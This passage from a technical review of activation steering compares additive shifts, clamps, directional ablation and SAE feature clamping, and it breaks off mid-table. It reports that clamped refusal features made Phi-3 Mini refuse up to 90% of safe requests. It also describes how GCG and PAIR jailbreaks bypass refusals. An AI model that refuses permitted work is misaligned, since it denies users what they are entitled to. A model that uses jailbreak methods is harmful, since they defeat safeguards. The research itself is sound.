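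For each behaviour, Raj built a vector by contrastive activation addition and chose the layer where it had the largest effect on validation questions. The best layers were about 35 to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, and 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen. Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at the chosen layer and measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text).

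A coefficient was acceptable if the largest drop on any of the three benchmarks stayed within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, judged by the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj chose the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none was useful. Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. The setting passed if the behaviour still moved the intended way by more than chance could explain and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget.

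| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Survived both tests | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The rates exclude combinations for which the best choice was not to steer. When those are included, a one-point budget produced a confirmed setting in only 9 of 56 cases. Almost all the settings that failed at that budget failed on capability, since 23 of the 24 kept their effect on the behaviour. Some of the failures may be due to statistical noise, because with 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, a confidence interval can extend more than a point below zero even if steering has done no harm. Raising the budget from 3 points to 5 confirmed only three more settings.

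The behavioural effects were almost the same on new questions, with an average gain in probability of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the validation questions. A gain of about 12 percentage points is useful but modest. The gain was about twice as large in Llama 2 and Mistral as in Llama 3.1 and Qwen.

Raj's comparison with control vectors looks more mixed when each setting is counted separately. There were 109 settings, each with 20 control vectors of each kind. The steering vector beat practically all of the equal-length random vectors in 105 settings, practically all of the KL-matched ones in 92, and practically all of the shuffled vectors in 79. For Llama 3.1, it beat practically all of the shuffled vectors in only 17 of 32 settings. The lower counts for shuffled vectors are in line with Luo and colleagues' finding that some shuffled vectors still point largely the same way as the original.

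The losses on GSM8K and Wikipedia text mentioned earlier came from the settings under the 3-point budget, and they tended to grow with relative strength (η). Across the 56 conditions, the rank correlation between η and the loss was 0.82 for Wikipedia text prediction and 0.57 for GSM8K, where 1 would mean that a stronger push always did more damage.

Multiple-choice results also predicted free-text responses poorly. Raj gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each response showed the behaviour.

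| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering towards refusal did not increase it, and steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions. Nobody checked the automatic ratings against human ones, so the small differences may not be real.

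Steering Llama 3.1 against refusal left 7 of 24 responses unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and steering it towards hallucination left 5 of 24 unfinished. Braun and colleagues had already warned in their 2024 overview that multiple-choice tests overstate the effects of steering. They described an evaluation on open-ended text in which contrastive activation addition had less effect than earlier papers had reported.

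A vector may also have a weaker effect on a new subject. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The effect kept its intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions, but only 9 of the 16 effects were statistically clear. Where the vector had clearly worked on its own subject, the median effect on the other subject was less than half as large.

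### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can backfire on many inputs even when the average gain is 12 points. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this on a large scale, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and looked at each question separately. In several datasets, the vector made the wanted answer less likely on nearly half the questions, which they call anti-steerable.

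A short calculation shows how one vector can have opposite effects. Let the model's preference be the score it gives the wanted answer minus the score it gives the unwanted one. For a small push,

change in preference ≈ α × (v · g)

where g is the gradient, a vector that describes how the preference responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. The coefficient and the direction are the same for every input, but g is not, because the later layers combine the activation with everything else in the prompt. If g points away from v on some input, a push along v lowers the preference there.

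Suppose a steering vector carries some of the intended concept but also a push towards answering "A". The concept adds 1 to the preference for the wanted answer on every question. The push towards "A" adds 1.5 when the wanted answer is A and subtracts 1.5 when it is B. If each is the wanted answer on half the questions, the preference rises by 1 on average, even though it rises by 2.5 on the A questions and falls by 0.5 on the B questions.

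Tan and colleagues randomised which letter went with the wanted answer, so that a preference for one letter should have cancelled out of the vector. Even so, questions in some datasets were much easier to steer when the wanted answer was A, and in others when it was B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", it also mattered which one was wanted. These formatting details explained a large part of the variation in how easily questions could be steered in some datasets, and very little in others.

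In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked in the activations for causes of unreliable steering. They used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind, building each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

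These percentages count every decrease, however small, so a vector unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half the questions the wrong way. Steering therefore has no consistent effect on a dataset at 50%, and is almost fully reliable on one at 3%.

Rewording the prompts used to build the vectors changed their direction, with cosines as low as 0.07 between vectors for the same behaviour, but between 29% and 43% of questions still moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. More data would probably not have helped, because the estimates are stable. In a separate analysis, Braun found that, for most datasets, vectors built from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors built from 500. Some questions move the wrong way because one direction doesn't suit all the inputs.

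Agreement among the individual examples did predict reliability. A difference-of-means vector averages many differences, one for each pair of wanted and unwanted answers, and it can be computed even if it describes hardly any of them. In the six datasets where steering worked best, most of these differences pointed roughly the same way as their average. In the six where it worked worst, they scattered, and some were at right angles to the average.

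This agreement and the separation between wanted and unwanted activations both predict reliability. Both depend only on the training examples, so a researcher can check them before steering. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions at one layer of a 2023 model.

Reliability also varies between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of their methods, function vectors, follows the additive rule. A function vector is meant to replace worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. Researchers build one by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain such examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream should then let the model do the task without examples in the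 prompt.

With the original settings, adding the vector achieved at least 90% of the accuracy obtained with five worked examples in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over the layer, number of heads and steering strength raised that share to 52%, but about a quarter of combinations still fell short of half the five-example accuracy. Task vectors, a related method that replaces the activation instead of adding to it, reached the 90% level in 35% of combinations.

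Function vectors encode tasks rather than traits such as honesty, so the percentages don't carry over directly to behavioural steering. The best layer and strength differed between models and between tasks, so behavioural steering probably also requires searching for them. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, although the method assumes that a handful is enough. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, vocabulary, attention type and several other features, and found no pattern that predicted where a vector works.

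## Setting a projection to a fixed value

An additive shift moves every token by the same distance. The hard clamp moves every token to the same place, however far that is. For a target projection s, the rule is

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

### What the clamp does to an activation

Since v has length one, the new projection is

ρ′ = ρ + (s − ρ) = s

while the remainder h⊥ stays as it was. Applying the clamp a second time changes nothing, because the projection already equals s and the correction s − ρ is zero. Applying an additive shift twice moves the token twice as far.

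The correction is large for a token far from the target and shrinks to zero at the target. Above the target it changes sign, so the clamp pulls down any token that lies too far along v. With the target at the wanted mean, s = 3, the four tokens move as follows:

| Token | Original projection | After adding 3 | After clamping to 3 | Change made by the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −1 | 3 | +7 |
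| B | −1 | 2 | 3 | +4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 | −2 |

The clamp corrects A, which the additive shift left on the wrong side of the boundary. A and B receive 11 of the 14 units of movement, or 79%, compared with 50% under addition. D needed no correction, but the clamp still lowers it by 2 units. A one-sided clamp, which acts only on projections below a limit, would leave D unchanged.

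The share of the clamp's movement that goes to tokens needing correction also falls when there are few of them. Suppose a text has one token like A and nineteen in-range tokens that lie 1.5 units from the target on average. The clamp moves A by 7 units and the others by a total of 28.5, so only about 20% of the movement goes to A, compared with 5% for addition. This advantage depends on the target. With s = 10, the clamp would move C by 8 units and D by 5.

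The clamp also erases all variation along the direction. If ρ̄ is the mean projection, the correction has two parts:

s − ρ = (s − ρ̄) + (ρ̄ − ρ)

The first part is the same for every token, so it is an ordinary additive shift, here of 2.5. The second part cancels each token's deviation from the mean. Some of that deviation may be useful. For instance, an honest answer that quotes a liar might need a low projection on the quoted words. Because of superposition, some of the variation along v probably belongs to other concepts, which the clamp also disturbs.

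Clamping fixes an activation's projection onto v, but its angle to v still depends on its length. If all four tokens' activations start with length 10, the clamp leaves them at angles of 71° to 73° from v. An activation of length 100 would end up at 88°, nearly perpendicular to v, so the clamp has the same weakness as addition on very long activations.

### Open and closed loops

Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, distinguish open-loop from closed-loop steering. Addition is open-loop because it adds the same αv whatever the activation, like a heater that runs for three hours a day regardless of the temperature. The clamp is closed-loop because it measures ρ before each correction, as a thermostat measures the temperature before adjusting the heat.

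However, the clamp measures only the projection, not the behaviour the projection is supposed to control. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. An earlier method set selected neurons to a constant, which amounts to a hard clamp on each neuron. Babu and colleagues instead measured the arm's height or speed at every step and adjusted the neurons accordingly.

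Without steering, the robot completed 71.4% of its tasks. Fixing ten neurons at 20 cut this to 27.4% when the aim was to raise the arm and to 1.8% when the aim was to speed it up. With a controller that used feedback from the measured behaviour, the robot completed 71% and 72.5%, respectively. But the controller barely changed the arm's average height and speed on these tasks, so it may have preserved the success rate largely by steering very little.

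A second set of tasks gives better evidence for feedback. On a measure of how high and how long the arm stayed raised, the feedback controller improved the score from 39 to 47, about as much as the constant did. The success rate was 46% with the controller and 12.5% with the constant. The controller affected speed much less than the constant did.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses the vocabulary of control differently. It treats a model's layers as successive moments in time, and the difference between the class means at each layer as the error to correct. In this framing, addition is also a feedback method, but it can leave part of the error uncorrected. The paper adds terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The feedback operates while the researcher computes the vectors from training prompts. An additive rule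 then applies the same vectors to every input, so it remains open-loop in Verdini and colleagues' sense.

### Removing a direction

Setting s to zero gives

h′ = h − ρv

which removes the part of the activation along v. Researchers call this directional ablation. They have used it in studies of refusal, and more generally to test whether a network relies on a direction. If v is the difference of class means, removing it makes the two means coincide, and a linear classifier can then no longer tell the classes apart. Later layers may still recover the concept from the remainder by non-linear means.

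In the four-token example, removal puts every token at 0, which is halfway between the class means only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that the zero vector need not represent the absence of a behaviour, because typical activations often lie far from it.

Suppose that every projection in the example were 23 units higher. The tokens would lie at 19, 22, 25 and 28, the class means at 20 and 26, and the decision boundary at 23. Honest and dishonest text would be as well separated as before, but removal would move the tokens 19 to 28 units to zero, although the class means are only 6 units apart. If the projections within each class have a standard deviation of 2, zero is ten standard deviations below the dishonest mean. Later layers would receive a value that almost never occurred in training,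 and the model could produce nonsense instead of text without the concept.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also makes the point that setting part of a network to zero to switch it off is arbitrary unless there is some reason to think zero is neutral. Common alternatives are the component's mean over a set of inputs, its value on a contrasting input, or the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

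How much it matters whether units are set to zero or to a mean value depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the loss of grammatical accuracy when selected units are set each way. The correlation between the two losses was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose mean activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ from zero.

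Setting a projection to its mean isn't always safer than setting it to zero. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. A unit's mean can be a value it rarely or never takes. If a unit is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half, its mean is 5.

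### Resetting to a reference value

Marshall and colleagues' alternative, affine concept editing, removes the projection and puts a reference value in its place. In the notation used here, it is a clamp with the target

s = ρ₀ + α(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

where ρ₀ is the mean projection without the behaviour and ρ₁ the mean with it. In the shifted example, with honesty as the behaviour, this gives s = 20 + 6α. Setting α to 0 moves every token to the dishonest mean of 20, and setting it to 1 moves every token to the honest mean of 26. In the original example, α = 1 gives s = 3, the clamp in the table above.

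The coefficient therefore has a different meaning in affine concept editing than in addition. With α = 0, affine concept editing still intervenes by setting every token's projection to the average level found in text without the behaviour, whereas an additive coefficient of zero leaves the model unchanged.

Marshall and colleagues tested the method on refusal in ten models. For a given α, behaviour varied less across different kinds of prompt than it did with addition. In Llama 3 8B, however, behaviour became nearly independent of the prompt only at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, somewhat beyond the two class means, so the projection is evidently not the only thing that determines whether the model refuses.

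The reference value mattered most in a recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Removing the direction made the model produce strings of unrelated characters, while setting the projection to the reference mean left the text coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that removal was a far stronger intervention in this network than in Llama 2. This fits the explanation that zero was an abnormal value for the projection in the recurrent network.

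### Calibrating a clamp for speaking rate

Verdini and colleagues made the most direct comparison of clamping and addition, in text-to-speech models. These models generate speech tokens one after another, much as a chat model generates text, and imitate the voice in a short reference recording. Once trained, they offer little control over speaking speed.

To find a direction for speaking rate, the researchers took 500 recordings of people reading aloud and made a fast copy of each, at 1.4 to 2 times the original speed, and a slow copy, at 0.55 to 0.8 times, without changing the pitch. The speaker and words were the same in each set of three, so the average difference between the fast and slow activations mainly reflected tempo.

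Two other sources of examples worked less well. Naturally fast and slow speech contained different words, and the resulting classes were only a sixth as far apart. When a model was told to talk fast or slowly, its fast and slow speech often differed in pitch and emotion too.

The steering direction v runs from the slow mean to the fast mean. The unmodified recordings supply a neutral projection, ρₙ, and half the distance between the fast and slow projections supplies a unit, Δ. A user then chooses a setting k, and the clamp's target is

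s = ρₙ + kΔ

so k = 0 means neutral speech, positive values mean faster speech and negative values slower. The neutral mean was not halfway between the fast and slow means, so the researchers had to measure it separately.

The additive rule used the same direction and unit, and added kΔv. The two rules make the same edit to a token at the neutral projection. They differ once the speech has changed speed, because the clamp then makes a smaller correction while the additive rule still adds the full kΔv.

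### The slow extreme

The first comparison used k = −2, a strong slow-down, on Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and CosyVoice2. Each model read one 17-word sentence, in 50 voices for Qwen3-TTS and 20 for each of the others. A speech recogniser transcribed the outputs, and the word error rate compares its transcript with the original text. Naturalness is an automatic rating from 1 to 5. Voice similarity is a cosine between the output and the reference recording. The final measure is the share of outputs that reached the length limit without ending.

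| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Addition | Clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Words per second | 3.54 | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| | Word error | 6.6% | 86.1% | 8.6% |
| | Naturalness | 3.39 | 1.98 | 2.76 |
| | Voice similarity | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| | Never ended | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | Words per second | 3.48 | 0.67 | 2.05 |
| | Word error | 13.5% | 40.6% | 9.1% |
| | Naturalness | 3.12 | 2.13 | 2.93 |
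| | Voice similarity | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| | Never ended | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | Words per second | 3.44 | 2.13 | 2.46 |
| | Word error | 7.3% | 55.3% | 16.2% |
| | Naturalness | 3.52 | 2.98 | 3.26 |
| | Voice similarity | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | Never ended | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Addition broke all three models in different ways. Qwen3-TTS lost the speaker's voice and almost never finished, while CosyVoice2 always finished but garbled the words. Clamping slowed the speech and kept it intelligible, but naturalness and voice similarity fell noticeably in Qwen3-TTS, and word error more than doubled in CosyVoice2.

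Verdini and colleagues attribute the breakdown to repeated steering. The model continues in the voice and pace of its own steered speech, so each push starts from speech that earlier pushes have already altered. They checked this by having Qwen3-TTS read a very long sentence in ten voices. The speech kept accelerating to the end with addition at k = 2, but with the clamp it reached a faster pace within a few words and stayed there. Text models also continue from their own output, so a fixed push could build up in them too.

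However, the same k changes speed by different amounts under the two methods. At k = −2, the clamp slowed Qwen3-TTS to 60% of its normal pace, while addition slowed it to 16%. The comparison shows that the clamp works over a much wider range of k, but not that it does less damage than addition for the same change in speed.

### Moderate changes of speed

The second experiment addresses this by fixing the change in speed instead of k. For each model and rule, the researchers looked for the settings that would make speech 1.25 and 0.75 times as fast, then tested them on 20 new sentences in five voices. The table gives the speed relative to unsteered speech, followed by the word error rate.

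| Model | Target speed | Addition | Clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.75 | 0.85, error 0.6% | 0.74, error 0.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.25 | 1.30, error 0.7% | 1.25, error 0.7% |
| MOSS-TTS | 0.75 | 0.79, error 5.0% | 0.72, error 8.5% |
| MOSS-TTS | 1.25 | 1.32, error 11.2% | 1.24, error 5.9% |
| CosyVoice2 | 0.75 | 0.72, error 1.1% | 0.73, error 1.7% |
| CosyVoice2 | 1.25 | 1.16, error 4.1% | 1.23, error 17.6% |

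At these speeds, the clamp has no general advantage. Addition had the lower error rate in four of the six cases, the clamp had it in one, and the two tied in the other. In two of its four wins, addition never reached the target speed, slowing Qwen3-TTS only to 0.85 and speeding up CosyVoice2 only to 1.16. Smaller changes are easier to make without causing errors, so these two results make addition look somewhat better than it is.

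The largest gap was in CosyVoice2's fast speech, where the clamp's error rate was more than four times that of addition. The missed speed target probably doesn't fully explain this gap. Verdini and colleagues applied the same settings, without retuning, to a public test set of 1,088 sentences in 666 voices. This time addition made CosyVoice2 1.21 times as fast, close to the target, with an error rate of 4.2%. The clamp made it 1.29 times as fast, with an error rate of 17.6%. Unsteered speech had an error rate of 2.4%.

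The cause is unknown. CosyVoice2 may depend on some of the variation along the rate direction that the clamp removes, but the researchers didn't test this.

Elsewhere on the public test set, the two rules performed similarly. In Qwen3-TTS, addition gave error rates of 1.4% for fast speech and 2.4% for slow speech, while the clamp gave 1.6% and 2.7%. In MOSS-TTS, addition gave 7.5% and 5.3%, while the clamp gave 7.9% and 5.0%. Voice similarity fell most with the clamp on Qwen3-TTS's fast speech, from 0.581 to 0.471. Even then, the steered voice was more similar to its reference than 99.9% of pairs of different speakers were to each other.

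Human listeners compared the clamp with ordinary time-stretching of the finished recording, not with addition. In 800 comparisons using Qwen3-TTS, they preferred the clamp 48.2% of the time and time-stretching 40.8%, and heard no difference in the rest. This small advantage was statistically significant only when the fast and slow results were combined. Time-stretching was much better for speeding up CosyVoice2, with a word error rate of 0.7%.

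Verdini and colleagues recommend the clamp for strong settings and long speech. For moderate changes, they recommend whichever rule the model tolerates better. Their data support both recommendations for speaking rate in English. Calibrating many other attributes, such as emotion, would be harder because they have no equivalent of time-stretching, which changes only the speaking rate.

### Clamping and addition in text models

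The evidence from text models is less favourable to clamping. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to make a language model include a given concept in its answers. They found no essential difference between clamping and addition, and recommend addition because it is simpler and takes about a quarter of the computation. *AxBench* (2025) found that clamping was worse than addition on average for sparse autoencoder features.

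These results are compatible with the speech experiments. Bao and colleagues learned the vector and its coefficient through training, which can adapt both to the chosen rule, whereas Verdini and colleagues used a fixed difference of means. The answers in Bao and colleagues' comparison were also at most 128 tokens long, so the effect of a repeated shift had little time to build up.

A more flexible version of the clamp lets the target depend on the activation. Bao and colleagues describe such a method, LoReFT, whose simplest form is

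h′ = h + (w · h + b − ρ)v

where training sets w, b and v. If w is zero, this is a hard clamp with the target b. Otherwise each token gets its own target, so the rule need not erase all variation along v. The added flexibility didn't produce better steering on the AxBench tasks. A version with four directions scored 0.70 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.78 on Gemma 2 9B, out of a possible 2. Bao and colleagues' additive vectors, trained to reproduce example answers, scored 0.74 and 0.82.

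### Easy to read, hard to change

Before comparing the rules, Verdini and colleagues had to choose a layer. At each layer of the three speech models, they trained a classifier on the activations to distinguish fast speech from slow speech. They also clamped that layer alone, once to k = 2 and once to k = −2, and measured the difference in speaking rate.

The classifiers were close to perfect at nearly every depth, but the clamp had almost no effect in the early layers, worked best around the middle and lost its effect towards the output. Classifier accuracy therefore did not predict where steering would work. The researchers chose layer 14 of 28 in Qwen3-TTS, 18 of 36 in MOSS-TTS and 14 of 24 in CosyVoice2.

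A classifier can pick up information that later layers don't use. After an early edit, later layers may recompute the rate from the preceding speech. After a late edit, too few layers may remain to turn the new value into different sounds. Both explanations fit the results, but Verdini and colleagues tested neither.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found a similar mismatch in speech recognition. They added vectors to three models to try to reduce errors for groups of speakers whose speech the models recognized less accurately. For a vector based on speakers' sex in the Whisper model, the correlation across layers between classifier accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. The classifier was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were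 13 for the classifier and 12 for steering. Classifier accuracy is therefore only sometimes a useful guide to which layer to steer.

Even a successful change to the projection may not change the behaviour. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, a classifier at the layer after the steered one labelled 8% of male speakers' recordings as female without steering and nearly 100% with one steering vector. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the final layer, the classifier's results were almost the same with and without steering, so later layers had undone most of the shift.

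Steering sometimes works better at a late layer than in the middle of the network. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, added vectors for factual concepts, such as which city completes a sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, steering at the middle layer had no effect, while steering at layer 22 changed the answers. Billa could predict this by applying the model's own output step to the activations at each layer and checking whether it produced the right word. It never produced the right word in layers 0 to 15, although a more complex classifier could find the information there. Across 24 concepts and five models, the test's highest accuracy at any layer correlated with the strongest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91.

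## Clamping features found by sparse autoencoders

The hard clamp fixes an activation's projection. A researcher can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to fix the strength of one feature on one token.

### From four steps to one added vector

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Encode the activation h as a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero.
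2. Replace the strength of the chosen feature, f_j, with a target c.
3. Decode the edited list back into an activation.
4. Add the error e, which is whatever part of the original activation the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The last step matters because SAEs lose much of the information in an activation. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% could be missing. Without this step, the model would continue from an imperfect copy of its activation even if nobody had changed a feature.

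With the error restored, almost everything cancels. Write ĥ for the reconstruction before the edit:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

e = h − ĥ

Changing f_j to c adds (c − f_j)d_j to the reconstruction, so the final result is

h′ = ĥ + (c − f_j)d_j + e = h + (c − f_j)d_j

The four steps therefore amount to adding the decoder direction, multiplied by the target strength minus the current strength. Software can skip the decoding, and for many SAEs it can compute the current strength using only the chosen feature's encoder weights. A top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features on each token, so the software must compute every feature's strength to determine whether the chosen feature is among them.

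A feature for a particular bridge is off in nearly all text. Where its activation f_j is zero, clamping it to c adds c × d_j, the same as an additive shift. The two methods differ only at tokens where the feature is already on. If f_j is 2 and c is 6, clamping adds 4 × d_j, while an additive shift adds 6 × d_j.

### When decoder directions overlap

Clamping a feature's strength is not the same as clamping the projection onto its decoder direction. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ have length one and a cosine of 0.3. Ignoring b and e, the projection onto d₁ is

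ρ = f₁ + 0.3 × f₂

because the second feature also points partly along d₁. The table compares the two clamps on three invented tokens, each with a target of 6.

| Strength of feature 1 | Strength of feature 2 | Original projection onto d₁ | Projection after feature clamp | Projection after projection clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

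The feature clamp leaves feature 2's contribution in place, so the final projection onto feature 1's direction varies from token to token. The projection clamp makes the projections equal by treating part of feature 2's contribution as if it came from feature 1.

The difference is clearest when the goal is to switch feature 1 off. On the third token it is already off, so clamping its strength to zero changes nothing, whereas setting the projection to zero would subtract 3 units of d₁ and unintentionally distort the other concept. In principle, the feature clamp is therefore more selective, provided the SAE has separated the two concepts correctly.

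Applying a feature clamp a second time can also change the activation, which never happens with a projection clamp. A feature's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction, so encoding the edited activation may not return exactly c.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to a high value. The model brought the bridge into conversations about other subjects and sometimes answered as though it were the bridge. Anthropic withdrew the demonstration after 24 hours.

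The feature came from the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained at the model's middle layer. It activated most strongly on direct mentions of the bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

Templeton and colleagues wanted two kinds of evidence before accepting a description of a feature: the concept should reliably be present when the feature is on, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. To test the first, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations against the description. The public demonstration provided evidence for the second, but a few striking conversations were not enough to establish how much else the clamp had changed.

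### Anthropic's study of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in the same model, varying a steering factor from −20 to 20. It measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

For all 29 features, accuracy held up reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply beyond that. These limits are approximate, because the researchers tried only nine settings and estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example from outside this range. The model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question while the researchers amplified a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a factor of 5, it completed the sentence and added a remark about nursing as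 a mostly female profession. At 12, it ignored the sentence and discussed women in elementary teaching.

Even inside the usable range, some features affected more than their labels suggested. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10%, but also age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by about 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature for immigrants taking jobs raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

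Anthropic attributes part of the problem to how people label features. A label describes the text that activates a feature, but turning the feature up may not make the model produce that kind of text. For example, turning up a feature that activates on discussions of bias might make the model more biased, less biased, or just more likely to discuss bias.

Amplifying either a neutrality feature or a multiple-perspectives feature generally reduced bias in all nine categories of a bias test. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on the test. Amplifying the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

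Anthropic describes the edit as adding a constant along the feature's direction, while *AxBench* classifies the same work as clamping. The distinction rarely matters for features that are inactive on most tokens, but the bias questions contain many words about age and gender, which would activate some of these features.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a feature to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer. They trained a top-k SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of the model. They then asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and took as candidates the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each candidate to 12 on 250 test prompts and looked for the one that most increased refusals of unsafe requests.

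The table gives results for the two best features and a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and resist attempts to get around its safety instructions. The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a test set that includes many disguised requests. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
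| Main feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Main feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Second feature at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 8.3 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |

Clamping the main feature made the model refuse far more unsafe requests, but also far more safe ones. Raising the clamped value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe requests by 5 points, but it also increased refusals of safe requests by 28 points and lowered the mathematics score by 34 points. With both features clamped at 12, MMLU accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

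The steered model scored lower on the benchmarks because it answered more questions incorrectly, not because it refused them. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, and accuracy fell in every broad subject area of MMLU, including on harmless mathematics questions. The model also chose option C much more often than any other. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain the losses either, since running the model on reconstructed activations without steering lowered MMLU accuracy by only 2.3 points and raised the GSM8K score by 3.2.

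The researchers then clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. This could lower the benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore don't seem limited to safety-related features, though two features are too few to show how common such losses are.

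Smaller targets did much less harm and were enough against one type of attack, GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model start complying. Clamping both refusal features to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 13%, with an MMLU loss of 3 points and no loss on GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues had expected refusal features to help here, since the string works by preventing a refusal from starting. Attacks that rephrase the request were harder to stop. The success rate of one such method, PAIR, fell only from 91% to 87% at a target of 4, and reducing it to 10% required a target of 12.

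Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off over a different range of targets. With one of its refusal features clamped at 2.5, the model refused 80% of unsafe requests instead of 60%, but its GSM8K score fell from 79% to 61%. With the feature clamped at 3, the GSM8K score was 7%.

### The disagreement about clamping and addition

In January 2025, *AxBench* compared clamping with addition on a much larger scale. It covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, using features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The models answered ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens while being steered to include a concept. A judge model rated the concept's presence and the answer's relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 2.

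The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each concept, five of the ten instructions were used to choose the strength and the other five to test it. The third rule in the table, a one-sided clamp, raises a feature's strength to the target but never lowers it.

| Rule | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
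|---|---|---|---|---|---|
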